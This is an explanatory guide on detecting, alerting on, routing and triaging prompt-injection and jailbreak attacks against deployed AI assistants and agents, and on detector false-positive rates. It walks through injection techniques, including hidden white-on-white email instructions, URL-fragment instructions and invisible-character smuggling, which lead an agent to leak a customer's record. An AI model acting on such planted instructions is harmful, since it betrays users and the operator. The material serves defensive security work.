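# Alerts, human review and logging for attacks on deployed AI applications

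## What happens between a detected attack and a human decision?

Companies that deploy chatbots, assistants and agents often run software alongside them to detect attacks. When that software flags a message or an action as suspicious, someone has to be alerted, work out what happened and decide what to do. Most of this procedure comes from ordinary computer security, where teams have handled alarms about viruses and stolen passwords for decades. It fits AI systems imperfectly, largely because attacks on them can consist of plain sentences.

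An AI application is a product or service in use that runs on an AI model. It can be a simple chatbot or an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output (for example, by calling a function) and feeds the result into the next prompt. The functions an agent can call are its tools. The operator is the organisation that runs the application, and the model provider is the company that supplies the model. One company can be both, such as an AI laboratory that offers a chatbot on its own model.

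Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The categories overlap, and product documentation often doesn't distinguish jailbreaks from direct injection. Reviewers will find it more useful to distinguish attacks by who sent them. A jailbreak comes from the user, while an indirect injection comes from a third party, and NIST notes that the user is in many cases the one harmed.

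Nobody has a good count of how often these attacks succeed. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean successes reach a public database. That may be right, but the gap could also appear if operators failed to notice successful attacks, and Microsoft (2026) warns that without proper logging, attempts to access sensitive information can go unnoticed. Security teams do investigate such cases. TechInformed reports that Microsoft issued a playbook for them in June 2026, citing prompt-injection attempts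 and unexpected data access in its Copilot and Azure AI services. But most published accounts of the procedure come from standards bodies and vendors, and describe how it should go.

### An example

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email, searches the customer database and can send email. One message asks about a late parcel but also contains white text on a white background below the signature, instructing the assistant to find another customer's record and send it to an address outside the company. A detector (a rule, classifier or model that marks an input, output or action as a possible attack) scans the message as it enters the prompt and flags it as a possible indirect injection. The flag covers only the text of the email and doesn't record what the assistant did after reading it.

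NIST describes a similar attack, in which an injected instruction makes a model in an email program forward messages to an inbox the attacker controls. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre endorses the rule that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an assistant that reads strangers' email should get no privileged tools. The retailer's assistant breaks that rule, which is why the flag deserves attention.

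### What differs from ordinary computer security

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which the attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat anything in the field as data. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the operator's instructions and a stranger's email. He concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection.

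A list of forbidden phrases catches only attackers who make little effort, since anyone can reword an attack in endless ways. The security team's existing sensors do not help much either. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network traffic shows an ordinary request and a successful reply. The attack need not involve malware or a stolen password.

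Attempts also take almost no effort. This was already true of password guessing, but with language models an attacker can automate the invention of new attacks as well as their delivery. NIST describes set-ups in which one model writes jailbreaks, a second receives them and a third judges the result, with no human refining the prompts and no access needed beyond the ability to send queries. However, David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be a sign that someone is preparing one.

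A harder problem for the reviewer is that a malicious prompt can work in one session and fail in the next, as Meghnagi and colleagues note. Microsoft's security blog makes a similar point, that a model may respond harmfully to a prompt today and harmlessly tomorrow. It contrasts this with conventional software, where the same input produces the same bad output, so responders can replay a failure, find the defect and check the repair.

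Commercial alerts only partly reflect this. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* has one alert for a jailbreak attempt that its filter blocked and another for an attempt that the filter detected but let through, either because of the operator's settings or because the filter's confidence was low. The two descriptions are otherwise worded almost identically. The model may still have refused an attempt that the filter let through, so somebody has to check what happened next.

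A plain chatbot's harm is in its answer, where a reviewer can read it, but an agent may do harm several steps after the attack. The retailer's assistant routinely searches the database and sends email, so neither action looks odd by itself. A reviewer would recognize a theft only by seeing that a stranger's email led the assistant to look up someone else's record and send it to an outside address. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore argue that reviewers need the linked sequence of steps, since a compromised session can run through several agents, searches and tool calls before its purpose becomes visible.

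### The path, step by step

The path begins when a user types a request or the application fetches a document or an email. The application then assembles these inputs into a prompt. An agent may repeat this process many times in one task, so hostile text can enter at any turn, including through a tool's output.

Next, software looks for attacks. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend three layers: rules that match known attack phrases, classifiers that look for malicious intent regardless of wording, and checks for unusual behaviour, such as a spike in refusals followed by a request that goes through. Some detectors also block what they flag. NIST cautions that detectors built on language models can also be attacked, and may fail in the same cases as the model they guard.

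The detections then need filtering, because there are too many for people to read. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's general guide for all kinds of computer system, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to use software to reduce large sets of events to a subset that people can review. A SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects and links logs and alerts from many sources, does much of this filtering. It might, for instance, combine forty detections from one conversation into a single item. Because real attacks are rare, false alarms often outnumber them among the items that remain.

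An alert is a detection that has reached a person or a triage system for a decision. In a large organisation, the SIEM typically ranks the alert by severity and sends it to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and responds to alerts. The rank determines who sees the alert and how soon. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the software should also open and assign a ticket for certain types of alert, so that someone is responsible for them.

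Triage, usually done by an analyst on duty, is the first sorting of alerts into those to close, investigate or escalate. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body whose advice suits small organisations, advises the analyst to identify the type of problem first, such as data exposure, prompt injection or misuse of tools. The analyst then asks whether sensitive data got out, whether the assistant changed anything and whether the system still works, as well as whether the attack is still going on and whether the agent holds broad permissions. The permissions indicate what the attack could have done, and the analyst can often check them well before anyone knows what actually happened.

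Investigation takes longer and may need other people, such as an engineer who knows the application. The investigator reconstructs the sequence of events from the logs, since running the prompt again proves little. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists questions for this stage, including whether anything got past the guardrails, whether the attacker deliberately altered a prompt, and whether the output contained sensitive information that an attacker could steal.

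If the answers are bad enough, the responsible person declares an incident, which is an event that review has confirmed as harmful or as needing a response. Definitions vary, however. Nelson and colleagues take theirs from US law, and it includes violations of acceptable-use policies, so a user's blocked jailbreak attempt could qualify. Meghnagi and colleagues require that the attack compromise the system, or the data and tools it can reach, which would exclude the same attempt. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore report very different numbers of incidents, so I would not compare such numbers without first checking which definition each operator used.

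Containment means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by ending a session or disabling a tool. Responders, the application's engineers, or software following a preset rule can do this. CoSAI asks responders and engineers to take forensic copies first, because resetting an assistant's memory can destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. For prompt injection, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends removing the hostile document or email so that the assistant cannot fetch it again.

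The order of these steps is less fixed than the list suggests. In CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection, software acts before the SOC is alerted. If the injection came from the user, the software suspends the session and calls for a human to review the prompts. If it came in retrieved material, the software filters or removes that material. If it was in the agent's own configuration, the software takes the agent offline. All three branches then lead to an alert to the SOC and an entry in the SIEM or a similar register. The retailer's email would presumably count as retrieved material. No step in the playbook checks whether the model had already followed the instruction, so whoever opens the alert has to find out.

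Reporting comes next, though some of it may start before the investigation ends. The response team informs managers and, where law or contract requires it, affected customers and regulators. If the attack exposed a weakness in the model, CoSAI recommends that the operator disclose it to the provider.

In the last step, the engineers who maintain the detector correct it. Nelson and colleagues call for tuning that brings both false alarms and missed attacks down to acceptable levels. Engineers can hardly do this unless they receive the triage verdicts, including those of "harmless". In a training workshop for Microsoft's Defender for AI services, participants practise the whole loop on a small scale. They deliberately trigger a jailbreak alert, a phishing-link alert and a suspicious-client alert, examine the evidence, tighten the controls and test again. Meghnagi and colleagues want the retest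 to include ordinary requests, because changing a guardrail can worsen the assistant's behaviour on apparently unrelated tasks.

### Who can review, and what each can see

Three kinds of people might judge a flagged interaction: the user, the operator's staff and the model provider's staff.

The user sees the conversation and knows what they meant to ask for, which no log records directly. A user who never requested an outgoing email can say so at once. But attackers can hide an indirect injection from the user. In a scenario Microsoft describes, a finance analyst opens a link to a news article and asks an AI tool for a summary. The link ends in a # sign followed by an instruction to make the summary highly negative. Browsers do not send that part of an address to the website, and people rarely look at it, but the tool copies the full address into its prompt. The analyst has done nothing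 unsafe and receives a slanted summary that looks normal. Another trick, ASCII smuggling, uses characters that do not show on the screen. In a jailbreak, the user sees everything but is the attacker. In the retailer's case, the customer whose record is at stake takes no part in the exchange and so cannot report the attack.

The operator's staff can see the most if the operator kept records of the prompt, the email that went into it, the model's output, the tool calls, and what the database and the mail server did in response. They also know what the application is for. CoSAI accordingly makes the organisations that build and run applications responsible for detecting incidents, filtering at the application level, and controlling what enters the prompt. But one person seldom has all the relevant knowledge. A SOC analyst may recognise an attack but not know whether the assistant normally emails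 records to outside addresses, while the support manager who knows that has probably never seen an injection.

CoSAI makes model providers responsible for the robustness of the model, its built-in guardrails and the infrastructure it runs on. Where the provider's terms allow it, its staff can see requests arriving at the model and may notice the same attack against many operators at once, which no single operator could. They can also see when the model asks for a tool call, but the operator's application carries out the call, and the provider learns the result only if the application passes it back to the model. If the model asks to email a customer record to an unfamiliar address, the provider's reviewer cannot easily tell whether someone is stealing the record or the customer has asked for a copy.

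## How does a detection reach the right person?

When the retailer's detector flags the email about the late parcel, it produces little more than a time, a score and the suspicious text, which isn't enough for anyone to act on. Routing turns such records into alerts for particular people. Software usually does most of the routing by removing duplicates, adding context, linking related detections, assigning a severity and picking a destination. The operator sets the rules for each step, and mistakes in them are hard to notice because analysts see only what the rules let through.

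Microsoft Defender for Cloud is a commercial product that monitors systems running on cloud services. It is a useful example because Microsoft publishes a list of its AI alerts, with a description and severity for each, so outsiders can examine the design.

### Which events raise an alert

Prompt Shields, a classifier in Microsoft's content filter, checks prompts for jailbreaks and either blocks or only flags those it detects. Defender then shows the result to the security team (singhabhi, 2025, *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI*). Defender runs in parallel with the request, so only the filter can block it. Microsoft states that Defender scans only text, not images or audio, so it would miss an instruction hidden in a picture.

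Other alerts flag instructions written in invisible characters, passwords or keys in the model's answer, and known phishing links. Several flag the way a user connects, such as through Tor (a network that hides a user's address) or with software that Microsoft associates with attackers. Others flag "wallet attacks", in which someone sends masses of requests to run up the operator's bill, and one flags an application that calls a tool in an unusual way.

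The alerts in this list don't clearly cover the retailer's email. Microsoft describes both of its jailbreak alerts as covering direct injection. Its alert for invisible characters does cover indirect injection, but it probably would not fire on the email's white text on a white background, which consists of ordinary characters. If the assistant's developers put incoming email in the same field as a user's question, Prompt Shields might flag it anyway. The analyst would then receive a "jailbreak" alert about an email, so an alert's label is weak evidence of how the attack arrived.

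The list also changes quickly. On 13 May 2026 Microsoft retired an alert for unusual sensitive data in a model's answers. On 1 July it moved its alerts for agents into Agent 365, a separately licensed service for managing agents, and warned that customers without the licence would lose them that day. Alerts about the models stayed in Defender for Cloud. Miller (2026), in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*, confirms the move and notes that it raises costs. The retailer therefore has to check which alerts it still gets. That depends on whether it built its assistant with Microsoft's agent tools or wrote its own program around a model.

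### Removing duplicates and linking related detections

An agent may send the same text to the model at every turn of a task, so one hostile email can trigger a dozen detections. Software can combine detections that share a session, a rule and a piece of text into one item. It should keep the count and the times, because a sender who tries forty different wordings is more worrying than an assistant that read one email forty times. When Appel tried Defender on a lab system, a single blocked attempt was enough to open an item in the general security queue. The item began "There was 1 blocked attempt of a Jailbreak attack" and then named the model.

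Linking groups detections that belong to the same attack. Defender does this for alerts from all of Microsoft's security products, so an AI alert can be grouped with one about a stolen password. Microsoft says Defender adds each new alert to an existing group if the two seem related, and otherwise starts a new group. It checks for shared users, devices, mailboxes and email senders, closeness in time, and sequences typical of multistage attacks, but the exact criteria are proprietary. Microsoft calls every group an "incident", whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, so the number of Defender incidents doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

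Defender keeps comparing the groups and merges those that match, unless an analyst has closed one of them, two people have given them different verdicts, or they are assigned to different people. These exceptions protect decisions that analysts have already made, but they can also keep related alerts apart. If an analyst closes Monday's blocked injection as harmless and the same sender gets through on Tuesday, Defender won't merge the two, and Tuesday's analyst has to search for the earlier attempt.

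Another gap affects customers who run several workspaces of Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Defender links its own alerts only with alerts from the workspace the customer named as primary. If the retailer's mail-server alerts go to a secondary workspace, someone has to manually connect the hostile email with the strange outgoing message.

### Adding context

Requests to a model usually come from the application's server, so an alert identifies the server but not the user unless the developer adds more information. Microsoft lets developers attach the user's ID, the user's IP address and the application's name to each request. An analyst can then block the user, or judge whether the behaviour is normal for that application. All of these fields are optional, and a request with a misspelled field name still succeeds, so the team may not discover the mistake until an alert arrives without the information.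 Microsoft doesn't support the fields for models that customers reach through its Model Inference service, although Defender monitors those models too.

Even correct fields would help the retailer little, because the user ID has to be an account in Microsoft's directory service, and a stranger who sends an email has none. The analyst needs the sender's address, the message's identifier, the customer record that the assistant opened and the list of tools it could call. The retailer's own software would have to add these.

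According to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*, a setting also controls whether alerts include the suspicious parts of prompts and answers. With it on, the analyst sees that text alongside the IP address, the user's details, the affected resource and suggested steps. singhabhi says the steps are included because analysts may still be learning about these attacks and their playbooks may be out of date. Microsoft also mentions traces of where the application's source material came from, which would matter a great deal for an attack injected through an email.

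None of this shows whether the assistant opened someone else's record. To find out, a reviewer needs an identifier in the alert that also appears in the tool and mail-server logs. CoSAI recommends logging a trace or session identifier.

### Setting severity

Defender's published list gives each type of alert a fixed severity. Before the changes of May and July 2026, the main alerts for AI applications ranked as follows.

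| Severity | Events |
|---|---|
| High | Phishing link in a prompt or answer; instructions in invisible characters; access through Tor; access from an address linked to attacks |
| Medium | Jailbreak attempt, blocked; jailbreak attempt, detected but let through; credentials in the model's answer; suspicious client software; wallet attack |
| Low | Unusual tool call; probing for the system's instructions or capabilities |

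These ranks reflect the kind of event much more than its outcome. Using Tor for privacy triggers a High alert, while an application revealing a password triggers a Medium. An unusual tool call triggers only a Low, though it may be the moment at which an agent does harm. The Low rank may be reasonable, since any update to an application could produce unusual calls, but it means that an analyst who works through the queue from the top will reach the tool call last.

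The two jailbreak alerts have the same severity, although a blocked attempt can wait and one that got through needs checking quickly. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) also gives nearly the same advice for both, such as keeping user prompts apart from the sources the application searches and testing against known jailbreaks. All of this advice is about preventing further attempts. The same post ranks the invisible-character alert as Medium, but Microsoft's reference list ranks it as High, so operators should check the severity on a live alert before they base rules on it.

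For agents that run on employees' own computers, Microsoft's protection ranks each alert from Low to Critical by assessed risk when it is set to block attacks. In audit mode, which records attacks without stopping them, it labels every alert Informational. That is reasonable for a trial of a week or two, when the team wants to learn how many alerts are false. But it also means that the alert for a real attack that succeeds in audit mode ranks below the alert for one that the software blocked.

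A better rule starts from how far the attack got and what the application could reach. The attack's progress has roughly four stages:

1. The filter stopped the text before the model read it.
2. The model read the text and did nothing unusual.
3. The model tried to use a tool for the attacker, and something stopped the attempt before it did harm.
4. The attack released data or changed something.

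An application's reach depends on its permissions. A chatbot that can quote only public information has the least reach. An assistant that can open the current user's own records has more, and one that can open anybody's records, send messages, make payments or delete files has the most. CoSAI similarly tells responders to rank by "blast radius" (how much an attack could damage), regulatory exposure and harm to customers, but leaves the operator to define the levels.

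The attack's stage sets the alert's starting rank, and the application's reach raises or lowers it. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot that only gives opening hours to swear, the attack has in a sense reached stage four, because the attacker got the forbidden output. But the result is only embarrassing, so the alert can wait until morning. The retailer's assistant can search the whole customer database and send email, so even a failed attempt to use those tools deserves attention within hours.

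The stage is often unknown when the detection arrives. Software can determine it by searching the tool log for anything the assistant did in that session after reading the email. Some operators give this job to an AI model, and a later section examines the results. If there is no log, it is safer to assume that the attack used everything within reach, then lower the alert's rank once someone has checked. This will overstate most cases, but ranking an alert too low is worse because people may never open it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had an alert that was ranked too low.

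Severity ratings should also take into account patterns across alerts. Microsoft notes that probing for a system's instructions may come before an injection, so a Low alert for probing and a Low alert for an odd tool call in the same session should together be rated higher than Low. A long run of blocked attempts that suddenly ends should also be reviewed. The attacker may have given up, but may also have found wording that the detector misses.

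### Choosing a destination

The places a detection can be sent differ in how much attention they demand. A log entry demands none until somebody searches for it. A dashboard shows counts and trends to people who check it during working hours. A ticket assigns a team a task with a deadline, often a few days away. An analyst sees an alert in the SOC's queue during the current shift, and a page interrupts the person on duty at any hour.

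For the retailer's assistant, with its wide reach, the rule would send four versions of the same attack to different places:

| What happened to the email | Severity | Destination | First owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removed it before the model read it | Low | Log, with a count on the dashboard | AI platform team |
| The model read it and answered only the parcel question | Medium | Ticket | Application team |
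| The assistant looked up another customer's record, but a rule stopped the outgoing email | High | SOC queue | SOC, with an application engineer |
| The assistant sent the record to the outside address | Critical | Page | SOC analyst on duty |

In the second version, no harm has occurred, but the email may still be in the inbox, and a model that ignored an instruction once may follow it the next time. The application team should remove the email and find out why the filter let it through. In the third, the assistant followed the attacker's instructions, and a single rule on outgoing mail prevented the theft. A slightly different request might have got past that rule.

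For a chatbot without tools the last two rows cannot occur, and the first two could both go to the log.

A vendor can change where a detection goes even when the attacks stay the same. Until July 2026, Agent 365's real-time protection, which checks an agent's tool calls as they happen, raised an alert for each call that matched a rule. Microsoft has replaced those alerts with "behaviors", records that analysts can search but that do not open an incident. According to Trent, a default rule allows suspicious calls, custom rules block them, and both kinds of event are recorded as behaviors. Recording a call without raising an alert makes sense if the call was blocked, but less sense if it went ahead, and an operator who wants alerts about allowed calls now has to write a detection for them. Microsoft also warned that existing blocking rules would stop blocking on 1 July until an administrator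 redefined them. A separate set of near-real-time alerts continued, but customers who missed the notice lost both the blocking and the alerts from their old rules.

Alerts can also fail to arrive because a connection is missing. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little or no programming, Defender can inspect a tool call, block it, notify the user and create an alert. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that without a connector to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks attacks, but no alerts reach its portal. An empty queue could therefore mean either that there were no attacks or that the alerts aren't arriving. The operator can check by sending a harmless test attack now and then and confirming that the alert reaches the person who should get it.

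### Who owns the alert

An alert's owner is the one person or team responsible for making sure it gets a verdict, even when others do most of the work. Four groups could fill this role.

The SOC should be the first to handle anything urgent, because its analysts already watch a queue and know how to preserve evidence. They usually can't tell whether an AI application is behaving normally, but the application team can. That team can also change the prompt or remove a tool, so it should own problems specific to its application. Larger companies often have an AI platform team, which runs the filters and model access that all their applications share. It should own the detector's settings, and it is well placed to notice one attack hitting several applications. The model provider sees too little of the application to be a good first owner, but it is responsible for weaknesses in the model itself.

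CoSAI gives an example of how to divide the work during an incident. Its matrix shows who is responsible for a task (does it), who is accountable for it (has the final say), and whom the responders should consult or inform.

| Task | Incident commander | AI or machine-learning engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
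| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Final report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the matrix, and most would have to. A retailer that rents its model may not employ a machine-learning engineer, and then those duties fall to the developers who built the assistant. More seriously, the matrix has no column for the SOC and no row for receiving and triaging alerts, so it only covers what happens after somebody has noticed a problem.

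A second CoSAI matrix does include the SOC, but it covers maintaining playbooks, the written procedures for each type of attack. In it, SOC staff define severity, impact and priority, and product managers are accountable for the result. Product managers know what an application is for and what it can reach, so they should have a say. They also have a motive to prefer rankings that keep the product running, which is a reason to have the security team agree to the final rankings. The matrix lists the SOC as responsible for connecting playbooks to the software that runs them, but lists nobody as accountable.

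CoSAI assigns incident detection to consumers rather than providers, but a company can be both, so the split does not fully settle who is responsible. CoSAI's provider category includes model makers, agent developers and companies that host models. If the retailer had bought its assistant from a software vendor, that vendor would be a provider to the retailer and a consumer of somebody else's model. CoSAI wants contracts to define each party's role in an incident. The retailer would therefore need to agree with the vendor in advance on who receives the alerts, how fast the vendor must answer, and who may switch the assistant off at night.

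### CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection

CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection routes each attack by the channel it came through. A program compares user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration with known attack templates. If nothing matches, the procedure ends. Otherwise, the program takes the containment step already described for that channel, sends the SOC an alert with the trace and records the details in an incident register.

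A responder can see from the channel what to shut off, but the channel is a poor guide to urgency. All four versions of the retailer's email came in through the same channel, so they would look alike to the SOC. CoSAI writes its playbooks in a standard format that software can run, with fields for severity, priority and impact. It fills in these fields for its playbook on poisoned training data, which has a severity of 75, but omits them from the one on prompt injection. An operator could fix this by checking, before the alert goes out, whether the assistant called a tool after reading the text and whether any data left the company.

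The playbook also has no branch for false alarms. Every match goes into the register as an incident, even a customer's harmless question that resembles a template. CoSAI does not specify which person should review the prompts when the attack comes from a user, and its playbook for attacks on an agent's memory sends the alert to an "AI Security Response Team" instead of the SOC. In a small company, the same two people may fill all these roles, but in a large one, each team could reasonably assume that another is handling the alert.

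### When nobody owns the alert

Suppose the retailer sends its AI alerts to a mailbox that the SOC, the support department and the developers can all read. The SOC analyst sees a Medium alert about a customer's email and leaves it to the support manager, who sees a message from a security product and leaves it to the SOC. Nobody removes the email, so the assistant may read it again the next time someone opens the case. Nobody checks the tool log or warns the customer whose record is at risk, and the people who maintain the detector never learn whether the alert was correct.

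An alert may reach someone who pays attention to it but lacks the authority to act. An analyst may be sure that the assistant is leaking records but not be allowed to disable it, and the only person with that authority may be asleep. CoSAI's lessons from past incidents include making clear who has the authority to disable a system or roll it back.

The remedies are simple but have to be in place before an attack. The operator can record an owner and a deputy for each application before launch and route alerts by the application's name, which has to be spelled correctly for this to work. If nobody accepts an alert in time, a timer can pass it to the next person, so that an absence only causes a delay.

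Splitting an attack between two analysts can also cause trouble. If one analyst takes the alert about the injected email and another takes the alert about the odd outgoing message, Defender will not merge the two incidents while they have different owners. Each analyst then handles only half of the attack until one gives up an assignment and somebody merges the incidents by hand.

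## How many alerts will be false, and how many attacks will be missed?

An owner can only deal with the alerts they have time to open, so the number of alerts matters as much as their routing. Most alerts about attacks on AI applications will probably be false, even if the detector did well in tests. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

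### The base-rate arithmetic

Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all interactions that are attacks, the recall *r* is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless interactions that it flags. Flagged attacks then make up *rb* of all traffic, and flagged harmless interactions make up *f*(1 − *b*). So

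precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the retailer's assistant grows to handle 1,000,000 interactions a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90 of the attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the daily review workload depends on the false-positive rate as follows.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
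| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 840 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 16 hours |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% | 8 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the retailer would need about 105 people reviewing alerts for a full eight-hour day. At 0.1%, it would need about 11. Better recall would barely improve precision. If the detector caught all 100 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, precision would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%.

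*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about ordinary computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged about one record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

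Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimate from experience in *Cutting the Fuse* that a ten-person team in an ordinary SOC can process about 300 alerts a day. If that holds for AI alerts, the retailer's team could handle the 90 true alerts and up to 210 false ones a day, so the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 0.02%.

A detector's precision can be much higher in tests than in live traffic, because attacks make up a much larger share of test sets. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, for a precision of 81.5%. The paper treats this as evidence that the detector is specific enough for production, but 5.5% of the test conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would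 give a precision of about 0.75%.

### More checks per task

The table assumes one check per interaction, but an agent may need a check on every tool result it reads. If a task involves 50 results, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless results, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. With a million such tasks a day, about 49,000 harmless ones would raise an alert, and precision would fall below 0.2%. To bring the false alarm rate back to 0.1% of tasks, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless result in 50,000.

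*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how false alerts add up over a task. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace, travel and banking tasks, with no attacks present. PIGuard, an openly available prompt injection detector, flagged 29.5% of the 339 tool outputs and at least one output in 59.8% of the tasks. The average task had 3.5 outputs, so about 70% of tasks would have had a false alert if the errors were independent.

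Part of the gap may come from differences in task length, but errors also tend to repeat. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool output that contained only the message "Password updated." It would presumably do so every time. Repeated errors are easier to fix than scattered ones. When Liu removed the field names from a similar set of outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of recall.

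Adding a second detector also adds alerts for people to check. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, reports that a combination of text detectors caught more attacks than each did alone. But the combination's false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors wrongly flagged different harmless texts.

### Error rates in published tests

Liu compared fifteen detectors on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and a small purpose-built detector on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. The table gives some of the false-positive rates from these studies. Its ranges cover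 different page formats for web pages and four protected models for user prompts.

| Detector | Harmless inputs | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Tool outputs, AgentDojo / τ-bench | 30.1% / 66.9% | Liu |
| PIGuard | Same | 29.5% / 11.0% | Liu |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Same | 0.6% / 0.0% | Liu |
| Horizon-Labs | Same | 0.0% / 0.7% | Liu |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted to detect injections | Web pages | 13.8–15.1% | Chen and colleagues |
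| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted likewise | Web pages | 3.8–4.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Web pages | 1.4–7.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| MTK, threshold set for 5% | Real user prompts | 11.6–27.2% | Tehabsim and colleagues |

Most of these rates are far above the 0.1% that already strained the retailer's staff. The web-page figures may overstate the problem somewhat, because the harmless pages were copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, and ordinary browsing includes many simpler pages. But Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on pages from the same collection, which gives it an advantage.

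An operator who sets a threshold before launch can get more alerts than intended, as the MTK row shows. Tehabsim and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK flagged two to five times as many of the real prompts as intended. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead brought the rate close to 5%, but MTK then missed nearly all attacks of some kinds. With Llama-3 as the protected model, it caught 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks that append an optimised string of text to the request.

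At a 1% false positive rate, no internal detector the researchers tested averaged more than 41.6% recall across the twelve families of jailbreaks. The 90% recall assumed for the retailer's detector is therefore optimistic. At 41.6% recall, it would miss about 58 of the 100 daily attacks, and precision would drop to about 0.4%.

Liu's results vary more between benchmarks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the Horizon-Labs detector caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. PIGuard, which was trained partly on BIPIA, caught 95.1% of the injections there but 2.1% in AgentDojo. Liu used published attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and regards his recall figures as upper bounds.

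Detectors are especially prone to false alarms on harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.988 on data like its training data, but flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related inputs from outside sources. No threshold brought that rate below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. Extra training on tricky harmless examples helped with examples the researchers had curated, but barely with the outside ones. An operator whose customers ask about phishing or passwords should therefore test the detector on those customers' actual questions.

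Much lower rates are possible for a narrow task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A check on the model's internal signals, which takes little compute, passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that takes more compute and helps make the final decision. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier version. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. At that rate, an application with a million queries a day would still produce up to about 500 false alerts daily. Recognising every kind of injection is also harder than recognising attempts to get help with these weapons.

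### Real attacks that do no harm

If a customer asks the retailer's chatbot to "ignore my last message", a detector could mistake the request for an injection and raise a false alert. Other alerts are correct but still need no response. A stranger may try to steal a record and fail because the model doesn't follow the instruction, or the retailer's own staff may be running a security test.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted such cases in ordinary computer security. The researchers studied the security operations centre (SOC) of a US supercomputing centre, where network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. For 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, they found the following causes.

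| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
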